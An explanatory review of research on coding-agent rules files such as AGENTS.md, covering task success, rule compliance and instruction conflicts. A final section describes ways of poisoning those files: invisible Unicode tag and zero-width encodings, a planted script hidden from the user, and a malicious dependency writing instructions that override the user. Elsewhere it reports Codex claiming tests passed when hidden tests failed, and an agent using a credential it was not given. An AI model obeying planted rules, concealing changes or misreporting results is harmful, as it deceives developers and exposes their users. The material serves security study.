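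The rule against installing new dependencies gave contradictory results. Removing it seemed to hurt the agent, but when it was the only rule, the agent failed 4 of 17 tasks it had previously solved reliably, which tied for the worst result of any rule. SWE-bench rewards small, targeted fixes, so a ban on refactoring suits it particularly well. A team that wants its agent to clean up old code probably wouldn't get the same benefit.

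The experiment left out project-specific rules, which made up 64.9% of the 25,532 rules the researchers collected. It therefore provides little evidence about lines such as `make check`, which are the strongest reason to have a rules file.

Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, had agents rebuild five small Python libraries from nothing but an AGENTS.md file. The researchers tried every combination of five kinds of instruction. GPT-5.4 produced a library that passed all the original tests in 13% of cases, while Gemma 4, a smaller open model, never did. Including more kinds of instruction did not reliably help. Real projects come with code, so this is mostly evidence of how little a short file can convey alone.

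Rules work better when researchers test and revise them before use. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini had a pass rate of 46% on one benchmark with automatically revised rules, compared with 31% with manually written ones, and used almost 40% fewer tokens with the revised rules.

*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that written guidance can improve task success. A model invented ten bugs to fix in a project, attempted the fixes using a draft of the guidance, judged the attempts and revised the draft. It did this for three to five rounds on each of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Over four trials, the agent then solved an average of 33.0% of the benchmark's tasks with the final guidance, 28.3% with the first draft and 25.5% with none. The gain from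 revision was statistically significant.

About 59% of the patches that the benchmark could evaluate worked, with or without the guidance. But with the guidance, the agent produced a usable patch for 14.5 percentage points more of the tasks, apparently because it reached the right file more often. The agent ran a small model, and the researchers limited its context to about 16,000 tokens, so each wrong turn used up much of the available space. In the ETH Zurich study, too, the weakest model gained the most from developers' files. Rules files may therefore help most when an agent has a weak model or limited context, though neither study tested this directly. The revised guidance was 63% longer than the first draft, and Shepard and Albrecht could not fully separate the effects of its length and content.

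### Whether written corrections prevent repeated mistakes

These experiments don't test whether a rules file stops an agent from repeating earlier mistakes. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) points out that SWE-bench tests whether an agent can solve an issue, not whether it avoids known kinds of mistake, and reports that no benchmark measures how consistently an agent avoids them over time.

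*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) reports a small direct test of whether written rules and automatic checks prevent repeated failures. For six weeks, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi used three agent tools to edit a personal repository of job applications, language notes and similar records, logged 118 failures, and added rules or checks to prevent many of them from recurring. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then restored the repository to its state before each of five fixes and repeated the original task three times with the fix and three times without.

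Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks. In three of these, the old mistake did not recur, even without the fix. For example, an earlier agent had quoted a decision that a later log entry reversed, so Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a rule about checking the newest entry first. Sonnet 5.5 checked the newest entry first in every run, with or without the rule. In the fourth task, the agent left outdated numbers in the documentation in all three runs without the fix and in neither of the two completed runs with it. But that fix was an enforced control, a script that blocked the commit until the agent corrected the numbers.

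The fifth mistake was overestimating how long a job would take. Sonnet 5.5 declined the task, but the older Sonnet 4.5 attempted it and overestimated in two of three runs, whether or not it had a written rule against overestimating.

Neither of the two written rules that the replays could test made a measurable difference. Three runs per condition can't rule out a benefit, and the original failures happened with other models, so the rules may have helped at the time. But if newer models no longer make some old mistakes, many lines in rules files will do nothing, because people add rules and rarely remove them. Checking for such lines need not be expensive, since the 30 replays with Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and used about $3.55 worth of tokens.

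There is even less evidence on rules that tell an agent how to respond to a failure. Zhang and colleagues compared sets of ten rules by type. The agent solved 63.8% of the tasks with rules about process, such as investigating the cause when tests fail, and 53.4% with rules about architecture. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Whether written security instructions make code safer

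Code can pass every test and still be easy to attack. Two 2026 studies measured whether written advice on secure coding helps, but both put the advice in prompts rather than rules files.

The larger agent experiment, Andročec's *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (November 2026), had Claude Code and Codex each build 100 web applications twice. The second prompt was the same as the first, plus a paragraph of security requirements such as hashing passwords, validating user input, protecting session cookies and keeping secret keys out of the code. Automated scanners then examined all 400 applications.

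The scanners reported an average of 20.1 problems per application without the paragraph and 13.5 with it. After adjusting for the type of application, Andročec estimates that the paragraph reduced reported problems by 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 40%. The reduction was similar for both agents. Most of it came from fewer simple omissions, such as missing security headers and cookie settings. Andročec did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of the reported problems.

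The security paragraph also roughly doubled the number of direct dependencies that applications declared, from 3.2 to 6.3 for Claude Code and from 3.0 to 6.5 for Codex. Some of the added packages had no purpose. Among the Node.js applications that needed no user accounts, 95% of those built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 45% of those built without it. The agents seem to have added logins because the paragraph required logins to be secure.

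Serious problems in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but serious warnings about their dependencies rose from 198 to 344. The rate of warnings per dependency didn't rise, so the increase came from agents choosing more packages, not worse ones on average. All the serious warnings that came only from newly added packages traced back to three packages, and the 12 applications that used only alternatives to these had no serious warnings. Naming approved packages in the instruction might avoid much of the problem, although Andročec noticed this pattern afterwards and didn't test it. Each extra dependency is also one more package that could tamper with AGENTS.md.

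Blain and Noiseux (2026) found a much smaller benefit in *Broken by Default*. They gave five models 50 programming requests each, with and without an instruction to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow, an error in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. With the instruction, the share of programs with a vulnerability fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, a difference of 10 programs out of 250. Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points, but Llama 3.3 got slightly worse. Errors in memory allocation hardly changed, even though the instruction mentioned overflow.

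Blain and Noiseux used a solver, a program that searches for an input that would trigger a flaw. This can give stronger evidence than matching suspicious patterns, but only if the solver's assumptions fit the real program. In the paper's main example, the solver can use any 32-bit number as input, whether or not a user could supply it. Some of the reported vulnerabilities are also based on pattern matching alone. The researchers founded the company behind the checking tool. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by the time of the study.

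The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Andročec's agents built whole applications and could add a missing header or cookie setting once for the entire program. Blain and Noiseux asked for short pieces of code, many of which required careful arithmetic about memory. When asked to review the code afterwards, the models recognized 70 of 89 proven flaws in their own work. Telling a model to review finished code for particular errors might therefore work better than telling it to write secure code, but the study didn't compare the two.

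It is uncertain how much of this applies to rules files. In Claude Code, a security paragraph in CLAUDE.md would reach the model much as it would in a prompt. But it would sit among many lines on other subjects, and the agent would usually be changing an existing project whose security settings someone had already chosen. Andročec expects the paragraph to help less in that situation and cites SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for real projects. Only 11.8% of the best agent's solutions were secure, and hints about the vulnerability didn't help. Malicious rules files meant to weaken code are a separate question, because an attacker needs the agent to make only one of the unsafe choices that a protective rule has to prevent.

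## Experiments on whether agents follow the rules

An agent can follow its rules file and still fail the task, so task success is a poor measure of whether agents follow the rules. To measure that separately, researchers need a rule that leaves visible evidence and that the agent would not have followed anyway. The ETH Zurich researchers came close when they counted how often agents used uv, but they mainly studied task success.

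### A rule no agent follows by accident

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a rule that told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. No model would add this comment by habit, and a program can check every function for it. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions on two TypeScript projects, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. In sessions without a rules file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. With one, Sonnet 4.6 added it to only 60% to 68% of functions in the main comparisons, even though the rule takes no skill to follow.

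McMillan mainly wanted to find out whether the layout of the file affects compliance, and found no detectable effect. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line one. In a 250-line file, it was 67.7% with the rule at the top and 61.8% with the rule at the bottom. Adding an AGENTS.md, or more CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, made no clear difference. Neither did a line in AGENTS.md that contradicted the rule by forbidding such comments inside functions. For length and contradiction, a Bayesian analysis favours no effect. For position and the number of files, the experiment could only rule out effects larger than about six percentage points.

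These results don't support Anthropic's advice to keep files under 200 lines, at least for one simple rule in files of up to 500 lines. Compliance depended much more on the task than on file length. Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 71.3% of functions when it built a new analytics page but to only 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The sidebar task was the only one that mainly involved changing existing code, so it is unclear whether such work is harder in general.

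Compliance also tended to fall during a session. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by an average of 5.6%, so an agent that started at 80% would be at about 69% ten functions later. The effect varied widely between tasks, and McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data. In about 10% of sessions the agent acknowledged the rule, but it still left the comment out of 28% of the functions in those sessions. Acknowledging a rule is therefore weak evidence that an agent will follow it.

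Wording can matter more than layout. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added a Python version of the same rule to the end of real rules files for 86 of the CTXBench tasks. They tested four wordings and counted a session as compliant only if every new or changed function had the comment. This standard is stricter than McMillan's, so the two studies' percentages aren't comparable.

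| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment") | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify ... without") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

All four sentences require the same thing, but Sonnet 5's compliance fell from 71.6% to 17.3% when the direct instruction was reworded as a prohibition. Zhang and colleagues found that the rules that helped agents solve tasks were all prohibitions, but that doesn't mean agents are most likely to obey rules worded that way. Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence of each kind, so something else about the sentences could explain the differences in compliance.

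The two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, mostly ignored the rule. They ran in a different harness from the Claude models, so the researchers can't tell whether the model or the harness was responsible. Either way, a team that shares one AGENTS.md among several agents can't assume a sentence that works for one will work for the others.

### Rules that go against the model's habits

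Unlike `// @tracked`, many real rules ask for something the model already does. If a file tells the agent to write clear commit messages and the agent writes them, the rule may have had no effect.

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tried to separate obedience from habit in 12 models. They built a library of 642 rules, drawing partly on public rules files, and gave the agents 60 realistic coding tasks with several user requests each. Every task came with 25 to 35 rules, which the researchers distributed among five sources:

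- the system prompt
- the description of a tool
- the description of a skill (reusable instructions for one kind of job)
- a project file such as CLAUDE.md
- the user's request

They scored each rule separately as passed, failed or not applicable, using the record of what the agent did and the files it produced. Programs alone decided about 13% of the verdicts, and GPT-5.2 judged the rest by a majority of three votes.

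To identify the models' habits, Huang and colleagues gave nine models tasks with the rule left out. They classed a rule as going against habit if at least five of the models tended to do the opposite. Where they lacked this evidence, they mostly used labels from an earlier review.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best, following 85.9% of all rules and 78.6% of those that go against habit. GPT-5.5 followed 83.1% and 77.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 82.5% and 78.5%. StepFun-3.5 had the lowest overall score, following 72.1% of all rules and 66.2% of those that go against habit. All 12 models did worse on rules that go against habit than on rules overall, by between 3.6 and 7.4 percentage points.

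The average gap of 5.8 points understates the difference, because about half of all verdicts concern rules that go against habit and therefore count towards both scores. The gap implies that models followed the other rules about 12 points more often than those against habit. The difference matters because the most useful lines in a rules file, such as `make check`, tend to go against habit.

The exact percentages are less reliable than they look. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of verdicts, it agreed with the original judge on only 62.1% of the 116 comparable ones, not much more than expected by chance. The data also can't separate models with adjacent ranks. The gap between all rules and rules that go against habit is more reliable, because it also appears in the verdicts that programs decided alone, where it averages 13.1 points.

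Evidence from ordinary projects is harder to interpret. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared 621 versions of rules files with 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force. They had a language model write a small program to check each suitable rule, and got an acceptable program for 4,123 of 6,552 rules. Agents followed the rules more often than not, but the rules split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they never followed.

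Part of that split may come from how few commits each rule applied to. The median rule applied to only three commits, and about a quarter applied to just one, so the compliance rate for those single-commit rules had to be 0% or 100%. Voria and colleagues also had no comparison without the rule, so they couldn't tell whether agents were following it or would have done the same thing anyway. Their method also misses many rules like `make check`, because running a command often leaves no trace in the finished code.

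### When instructions conflict

The vendors' documentation doesn't make clear which instruction takes priority when two conflict. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues gave nine older models pairs of opposite style rules, with the two rules in different sources. They then swapped the rules between the sources so that neither source had an advantage. The table shows how the sources ranked in these conflicts and what share of each source's rules the 12 models followed in the main benchmark.

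| Source of the rule | Rules followed in the main benchmark | Average rank in conflicts (lower wins more often) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 83.1% | 3.78 |
| Project file | 79.1% | 2.22 |
| Skill description | 78.6% | 4.56 |
| System prompt | 73.6% | 2.22 |
| User's request | 54.5% | 2.22 |

The benchmark percentages don't show which source of rules works best, because the researchers put different rules in different places. For instance, all the scored rules in the user's request went against what agents usually do, which helps explain the low figure for that source.

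The conflict experiment is a fairer comparison. The strengths that Huang and colleagues estimated imply that agents would follow a project file over a tool description in about three-quarters of conflicts, and over the user's request in about half. Under the AGENTS.md convention, the user's request should always take precedence. However, the experiment used only four artificial conflicts, and only six of the nine models produced the full ranking when the researchers analysed them individually.

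A rules file can also conflict with the project's code, usually because the team changed the code and forgot to update the file. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 Python projects in which the file asked for one convention and the existing code used another, such as `print` instead of logging. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. They followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices, even when they noticed the conflict. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

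Xu and Wu reduced the effect of outdated conventions by adding one sentence to the user's personal rules file, saying that the existing code takes precedence. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the test pass rate rose from 89.4% to 100%. They attribute the original behavior to how the model receives the two sources. The rules file arrives as an instruction, while code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority.

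### A clash inside one file

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Sandeep Dhuri reports what happened when two lines of the same rules file conflicted, which he had not planned to test. Dhuri preregistered the study, depositing the hypotheses and analysis code before the agents ran, in October 2026. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 5.5, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with a DeepSeek model.

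The agents worked on small web services for payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control. Each service had about 60 to 125 lines of main code, a three-step task, and 5 to 12 hidden tests at the final step. Claude Code worked on 20 of these services, and Dhuri compared the other agents on 12. Each agent worked under three conditions: with no rules file, with a 278-word rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that had no checkable rules.

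The rules file covered matters such as exact arithmetic for money, time zones, password storage and safe database queries. It had little opportunity to improve the code. Dhuri's automatic checkers flagged 31 possible bugs across all three conditions, and every one turned out to be a false alarm. The hidden tests gave these results:

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
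| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex lost because of a line in Dhuri's file that required an idempotency key for anything a caller might retry, such as a payment call. An idempotency key is a unique label that the caller sends with each request, so that the service can recognise a repeat and avoid charging the card twice. Another line told the agent to implement exactly what each task asked.

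One task, for example, called for a way to issue access credentials to other programs. The task description did not require idempotency keys, but Codex followed the idempotency line and made the service require a key with every such request. Codex's own tests sent the key, so they passed. Dhuri had written the hidden tests from the task description, so they sent no key, and two of the three failed. The later steps built on the same code and had the same problem.

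The same thing happened in six of Codex's 12 services, and in four of them its hidden-test score fell below half. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed when fewer than half of the hidden tests did. Its own tests did pass. It also named the extra requirement, but did not say that the task had left it out.

Dhuri accepts that Codex's reading was defensible. The file also included instructions to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement but not to invent scope. The other three agents followed the task instead. The hidden tests encode Dhuri's own reading, so the lower score doesn't mean Codex became worse at programming. A test that scored only obedience to the idempotency line might have ranked Codex first.

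The size of the drop also depends on the experiment's design. The services are tiny, so one extra requirement can make most of a test suite fail, and Dhuri scored only one run of each combination. The average loss across all matched pairs was 7.7 points, but it falls to 1.3 without Codex. Still, a team writes the file once and every agent reads it. The payments team could avoid the problem by naming the exact operations that need a key.

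### Forbidden requests and a filter

Dhuri also tested whether Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode respect limits, using four kinds of task, each with an extra rule in the rules file about the limit being tested. In the first, the approved address refused the agent's request, but the agent could have completed the job through an old address marked "do not use". In the second, the agent's access token didn't work, a more powerful one was in a nearby file, and the documentation described a destructive administrative command. In the third, material such as a README or a code comment contained a hidden instruction to send the token to a certain address. In the fourth, a project file recommended an invented package for a job that Python's standard library could do.

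In the first three kinds of task, 90 runs had a filter between the agent and a mock online service. The filter blocked and logged any request on a fixed list of forbidden requests, without using a language model. Half of these runs had the rules file and half had no file. Agents attempted forbidden requests in five runs, two with the rules file and three with no file, and the filter blocked all 11 requests. All five runs used OpenCode. With the neutral file and no filter, forbidden requests reached the mock service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service itself refused them in three of those seven.

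These numbers can't show whether the rules file makes an agent more careful. Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the filter, but because of a script error they ran only with it. The study therefore counts attempts at prohibited actions in those conditions and can't show how often agents would have carried them out without the filter. Each condition also had only 15 runs for each kind of task, and Dhuri had decided in advance not to draw conclusions from fewer than 20. The agents' permission prompts were deliberately off, so the results don't show what those prompts would have stopped.

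One behavior did change with the rules file. In all five runs without a file and four of five with the neutral file, OpenCode used the powerful token it had found. The rules file forbade using credentials that the agent had not received for the task. With that rule, OpenCode tried to use such a token in one of five runs, and the filter blocked it before it reached the service. The rule may well have helped, but five runs per condition are too few to be sure.

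### Turning written rules into checks

Dhuri's filter works only for requests that someone has listed in advance. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that creates checks from the rules file itself. The tool first splits the file into separate rules and has a language model rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone. For instance, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. A model then sorts the rules by what a checker would need to inspect, and Claude Code writes small programs to check most of them.

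To enforce a rule against running `npm run compile`, ContextCov puts a script named `npm` where the computer will find it before the real program. When the agent runs `npm`, the script either blocks the command and displays the rule or passes the command to the real `npm`. For rules about coding style, ContextCov searches the structure of the code for forbidden patterns. For rules about dependencies between parts of the project, it maps which files import which. For rules that need judgement, a language model reviews the code and can only issue warnings.

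Most of the checks run outside the agent's model, like a harness's built-in permission rules. A model still has to interpret each rule, but it does so before the agent starts work, and developers can read and correct the resulting program. An agent could bypass the scripts by calling the real `npm` by its full path, so they are not a security barrier. Sharma designed them for well-intentioned agents that make mistakes.

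Sharma tested ContextCov on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using OpenCode with GPT-5.2. The final code complied with the rules in 67.0% of tasks when the agent had only the rules file, 88.3% when ContextCov also checked its work, and 50.3% when a second language model acted as reviewer.

The gain of 21 points probably overstates the improvement, mainly because ContextCov measured compliance with its own checks. The agent could revise its work up to five times in response to those checks, so some gain was almost certain. The agent with only the rules file received no feedback. The model reviewer had the same limit of five rounds, but the final score didn't depend on passing its review.

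The checks also make mistakes. People reviewed a sample of 384 violations that the checks had found in the projects' existing code and agreed with 82.8% of them. About one warning in six was wrong, and this figure doesn't include violations that the checks missed. A model wrote the AGENTS.md files from the projects' contributor guides and settings, and rules from such sources may be easier to check than those that developers write for agents.

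On SWE-bench's own tests, a more independent measure, the agent solved 57.3% of tasks with ContextCov and 53.0% with the rules file alone (p = 0.031). This is some evidence that the checks didn't hinder the agent and may have helped it. But Sharma made three such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction. The checks also increased the average time per task from 328 to 422 seconds.

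### How obedience helps an attacker

An agent that reliably follows an instruction to run `make check` may also run an attacker's replacement for it. Xu and Wu's results suggest that contradictory code may not stop the agent, since agents followed outdated files even when they noticed the conflict. The sentence that gives priority to existing code might help against a planted coding convention, but it would help less against a planted command if nothing in the code showed which command was right.

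Partial obedience is also a bigger problem for the team than for the attacker, who may need the agent to obey a planted line only once. Suppose an agent follows the rule against opening `config/live-keys.env` in 95% of the sessions where it would otherwise open the file. It will still open the file in about one in 20 of them. If an attacker's planted line succeeds in stealing the keys in only 20% of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the attacker has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten sessions.

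These compliance rates may not hold for malicious instructions. A model that follows a harmless instruction to add `// @tracked` may refuse to send a secret to a stranger. In Dhuri's 45 runs with a hidden instruction, agents contacted the planted address or tried to in only six, and they pointed out the instruction in 27. In another six, the filter removed the instruction before the agent could read it. But those instructions were in documentation, data and other material that an agent has less reason to obey than its rules file.

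Checks built from the rules file don't solve this problem, because they enforce any rule in the file. Sharma assumes that authorised maintainers wrote it. ContextCov also interprets unclear rules strictly, so "use pnpm" blocks three competing package managers throughout the project. If an attacker replaced the payments team's test command and banned the old one, ContextCov could block `make check` and direct the agent to the attacker's script. Dhuri's filter avoids this weakness because its list of forbidden requests didn't come from the rules file.

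## Security demonstrations: how a rules file is poisoned

An agent can only obey a planted line if someone gets that line into a file the agent loads. Security researchers have shown several ways to do this since early 2025. They typically build one attack, run it on a real product and publish what happened. Their reports explain well how the attacks work but give little idea of how often they would succeed.

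### Ways into the file

Five routes matter most, and they differ in how much access the attacker needs:

- Shared template: the attacker publishes a useful-looking rules file on a forum, in a starter kit or in a public collection, and developers copy it.
- Pull request: the attacker proposes a change to a project's rules file, perhaps alongside a real improvement, and a maintainer accepts it.
- Forked repository: a fork is a separate copy of a whole project, including its rules file. The attacker can publish a poisoned fork, or poison the original and let other people copy it.
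- Compromised account: the attacker steals a maintainer's login and edits the file directly.
- Malicious dependency: the attacker gets a package into the project, and the package's code writes to the file.

Karliner (2025) describes the first two in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* and warns that poisoned rules often survive forking. If the original project later deletes the planted line, existing forks keep it until their owners update them.

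An attacker who has no connection to the victim can use a shared template. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) considers an attacker who adds an instruction to a harmless rules file, uploads the altered file to a repository or marketplace, and separately publishes a malicious package. The instruction is meant to make the victim's agent import that package whenever a task would normally call for a particular genuine one. The attacker then only has to wait for someone to copy the file, and many of the developers in Cai and colleagues' survey copy other people's rules.

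A pull request can do harm before anyone accepts it. Maintainers often download a proposed change to test it, and an agent they start in that folder may load the proposed rules file. An attacker with a stolen account can change the file directly, without a pull request. That change is most likely to go unnoticed if only the account's owner looks at the file, and most of the `.cursorrules` files that Sun and colleagues studied had only one contributor.

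The Hacker News (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers tried the pull-request and dependency routes. Waizman (2026) points out in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* that any process able to write to the file can also poison it, including another agent that has read untrusted material. A website can even save an AGENTS.md to a visitor's Downloads folder without asking, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026).

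In the payments team's file, an added sentence might sit between the first two rules:

```
- Run the tests with `make check`. Plain `pytest` does not start
  the fake processor, so the refund tests fail.
- [PAYLOAD, worded as one more step in running the tests]
- Store amounts as whole cents, never as decimals.
```

The test instructions are a good place for the added rule because people expect commands there and the agent needs those instructions for almost every task. The position probably matters more for human readers than for the model, since McMillan detected no effect of position on obedience. But the team's file has only four rules, so a maintainer would probably notice a fifth. Pillar Security avoided this problem in its demonstration by making the extra text invisible.

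### Pillar's "Rules File Backdoor"

Pillar, a company that sells security for AI systems, published its demonstration in March 2025. Its researchers began with a rule for Cursor that looked harmless. According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, the visible text was an instruction to follow best practices for HTML5, the language of web pages.

The same file contained further instructions, in characters that don't appear on screen, to add a script from an outside website to the end of every file. To make this seem legitimate, the researchers wrote that the script was necessary for the project's security and was company policy. They also told the agent not to mention the script in replies to the user.

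The researchers then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The page it produced contained a script tag with an address the attacker controlled. Such a tag makes a visitor's browser fetch and run a program from that address, so the attacker can later change what visitors' browsers run. Cursor's reply didn't mention the tag. Pillar repeated the attack on GitHub Copilot and got the same result.

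Karliner's claim that the malicious code bypasses typical code reviews is only partly true. The invisible characters were in the rules file, but the script tag was ordinary text in the new page, visible to any developer who read it. An unfamiliar web address would stand out on a page of 20 lines but would be much easier to miss among 2,000 lines of new code, especially if the agent's summary didn't mention it.

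Karliner also lists payloads that might be harder to spot, such as instructions to use weak encryption or to leak passwords through debugging code. The demonstration covered only the script tag.

### How text can be invisible

Computers store text as numbers, and Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to each character. A program displays a character by looking up its shape, but some characters have no shape of their own. One of these, the zero-width joiner, makes neighbouring characters combine. Some Indian scripts and many emoji depend on it.

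Unicode also has a block of "tag" characters that mirror ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. Unicode's designers meant them for labelling the language of a text, and some flag emoji now use them. Many programs don't display these characters, according to *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red. A sentence written in tags can therefore be hidden between two visible words without leaving a gap.

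Unless the harness filters the text, it sends the model every character in the file, including those that are invisible on screen, and the tokenizer converts them to tokens like any other text. Embrace The Red suggests that models can interpret Unicode tag characters because their training data contained some.

Another way to hide text is to use two different zero-width characters as the 0 and 1 of a binary code, with eight of them for each letter. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) gives the example of a 12-character instruction that becomes 96 invisible characters. Pillar's report also mentions bidirectional markers, which exist for mixing scripts such as English and Arabic but can make text appear on screen in a different order from how it is stored.

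A model that receives hidden text won't necessarily act on it. Graves tested this with 30 trivia questions, each containing a hidden instruction to give a wrong answer. Without hints or tools, the five models followed the hidden instruction in at most 1.1% of cases. When they could run Python code but had no hint, the rate was between 0% and 11%.

The models followed hidden instructions at high rates only when they could run code and the system prompt disclosed that there was hidden text. Claude Opus 4 then followed every instruction written in tags. GPT-5.2 followed almost none of those, but it followed about 70% of the instructions in the zero-width code. An attacker may therefore need to know which model the victim uses, or include both encodings.

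These results don't fit well with Karliner's description of hidden text as fully readable by AI models. But they may understate the risk from a rules file. In Graves's test, the hidden instruction competed with a visible question, while Pillar's added a step to a task the agent could still complete. Pillar's text also arrived as project guidance, which an agent has more reason to follow.

The harness also affects whether an attack works. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* reports that in 2025 the code editor Windsurf, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, followed instructions in a file that looked empty. Two other coding agents, Amp and Amazon Q Developer, had protections against this.

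In February 2026 the same blogger hid instructions in a copy of a skill that OpenAI had published. With auto-approval for shell commands on, Claude Code followed them and ran a command. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* reports that a few days later Claude Code consistently detected the hidden text and refused. The blogger couldn't tell whether Anthropic had made the change on purpose.

### NVIDIA's malicious dependency

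NVIDIA's security researchers used plain, visible text in their attack on Codex, which they reported to OpenAI in July 2025 and published in April 2026. They relied on the rules file appearing during a task, when the developer had no reason to look for it.

The test project was a tiny Go program that printed "Hello, World!" using an outside library the researchers had written. A developer asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI", and Codex started work in a fresh, isolated environment with the agent's internet access off.

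During the build step, the library's code ran and checked for a setting present in Codex's environment. It found the setting and wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project folder. On an ordinary developer's computer, which lacks the setting, the code would have done nothing suspicious. The file contained instructions to make every Go program wait five minutes before doing anything, to keep this out of all summaries and commit messages, and to treat these instructions as more important than the user's.

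Codex found the file and followed it. It added the five-minute delay and a comment asking any AI that summarized the change not to mention the delay. A summarizing model then wrote the pull request description and left the delay out. This second step was an ordinary indirect prompt injection, because the summarizing model took an instruction from a comment in the code it was describing.

NVIDIA reports that the library created AGENTS.md as an untracked file, so it was not in the project's recorded history. Someone reviewing the pull request might therefore see the delay but not the instructions that caused it.

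The attack was easy to notice, though. Both the five-minute delay and the comment were in plain English in the changed code. The program also still printed "Hello, World!" instead of the greeting the user had requested, because the planted instructions included one to ignore the user's request. A real attacker would presumably let the agent finish the requested task as well.

### Why one success is not a success rate

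Each demonstration shows that the attack worked against a particular product at a particular time. Neither Pillar nor NVIDIA looked for real victims. They also don't report how many attempts they made or how many failed, so the attack could work every time or only once in 20 attempts.

Research on skills shows the difference, because the same group did both kinds of study. Like rules files, skills consist mostly of instructions, but an agent loads a skill only when a task seems to need it. In the first study, *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) added an instruction to a PowerPoint skill that Anthropic had published. The agent was to run a "backup" script after each edit, and the script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. When Claude Code asked for permission to run Python commands,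 the researchers chose the option not to be asked again. That approval, given for ordinary editing, also covered the upload. Claude Code told the user that it had made a backup.

The group then measured how often such attacks succeed. In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) planted instructions that no agent should carry out, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. Each model ran in its own vendor's harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5% of the instructions and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 68.3%, a difference that one successful attack on each model would not have shown.

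Repeated attempts also make an attack look more reliable than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed 46.3% of the harmful instructions in single runs. When the researchers tried each instruction at five positions in the skill file, 66.7% worked at least once, although this was on a smaller set of instructions. Anyone preparing a demonstration can adjust the payload, try again, and publish the run that worked. An attacker can also keep trying, as long as failed attempts don't give the attack away.

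### Whether the user is responsible

Pillar reported its findings to Cursor on 26 February 2025. According to Karliner's timeline, Cursor replied on 6 March that users were responsible for the risk, and it did not change its position after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub replied on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, GitHub (2025) nevertheless introduced a warning for files with hidden text and linked to Pillar's report, though users still have to inspect the characters themselves.

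Cursor's position is reasonable for visible rules, because a developer who copies a stranger's rules file without reading it takes a risk, just as with a stranger's code. The position is much less convincing for text that the developer's tools don't display, since careful reading wouldn't reveal it.

GitHub's reply was about the agent's output, where Pillar's script tag was visible, so it is a better answer to that demonstration. But it only works if the damage comes after the user accepts something. If the payload is a command, the agent may run it before there is any code to review.

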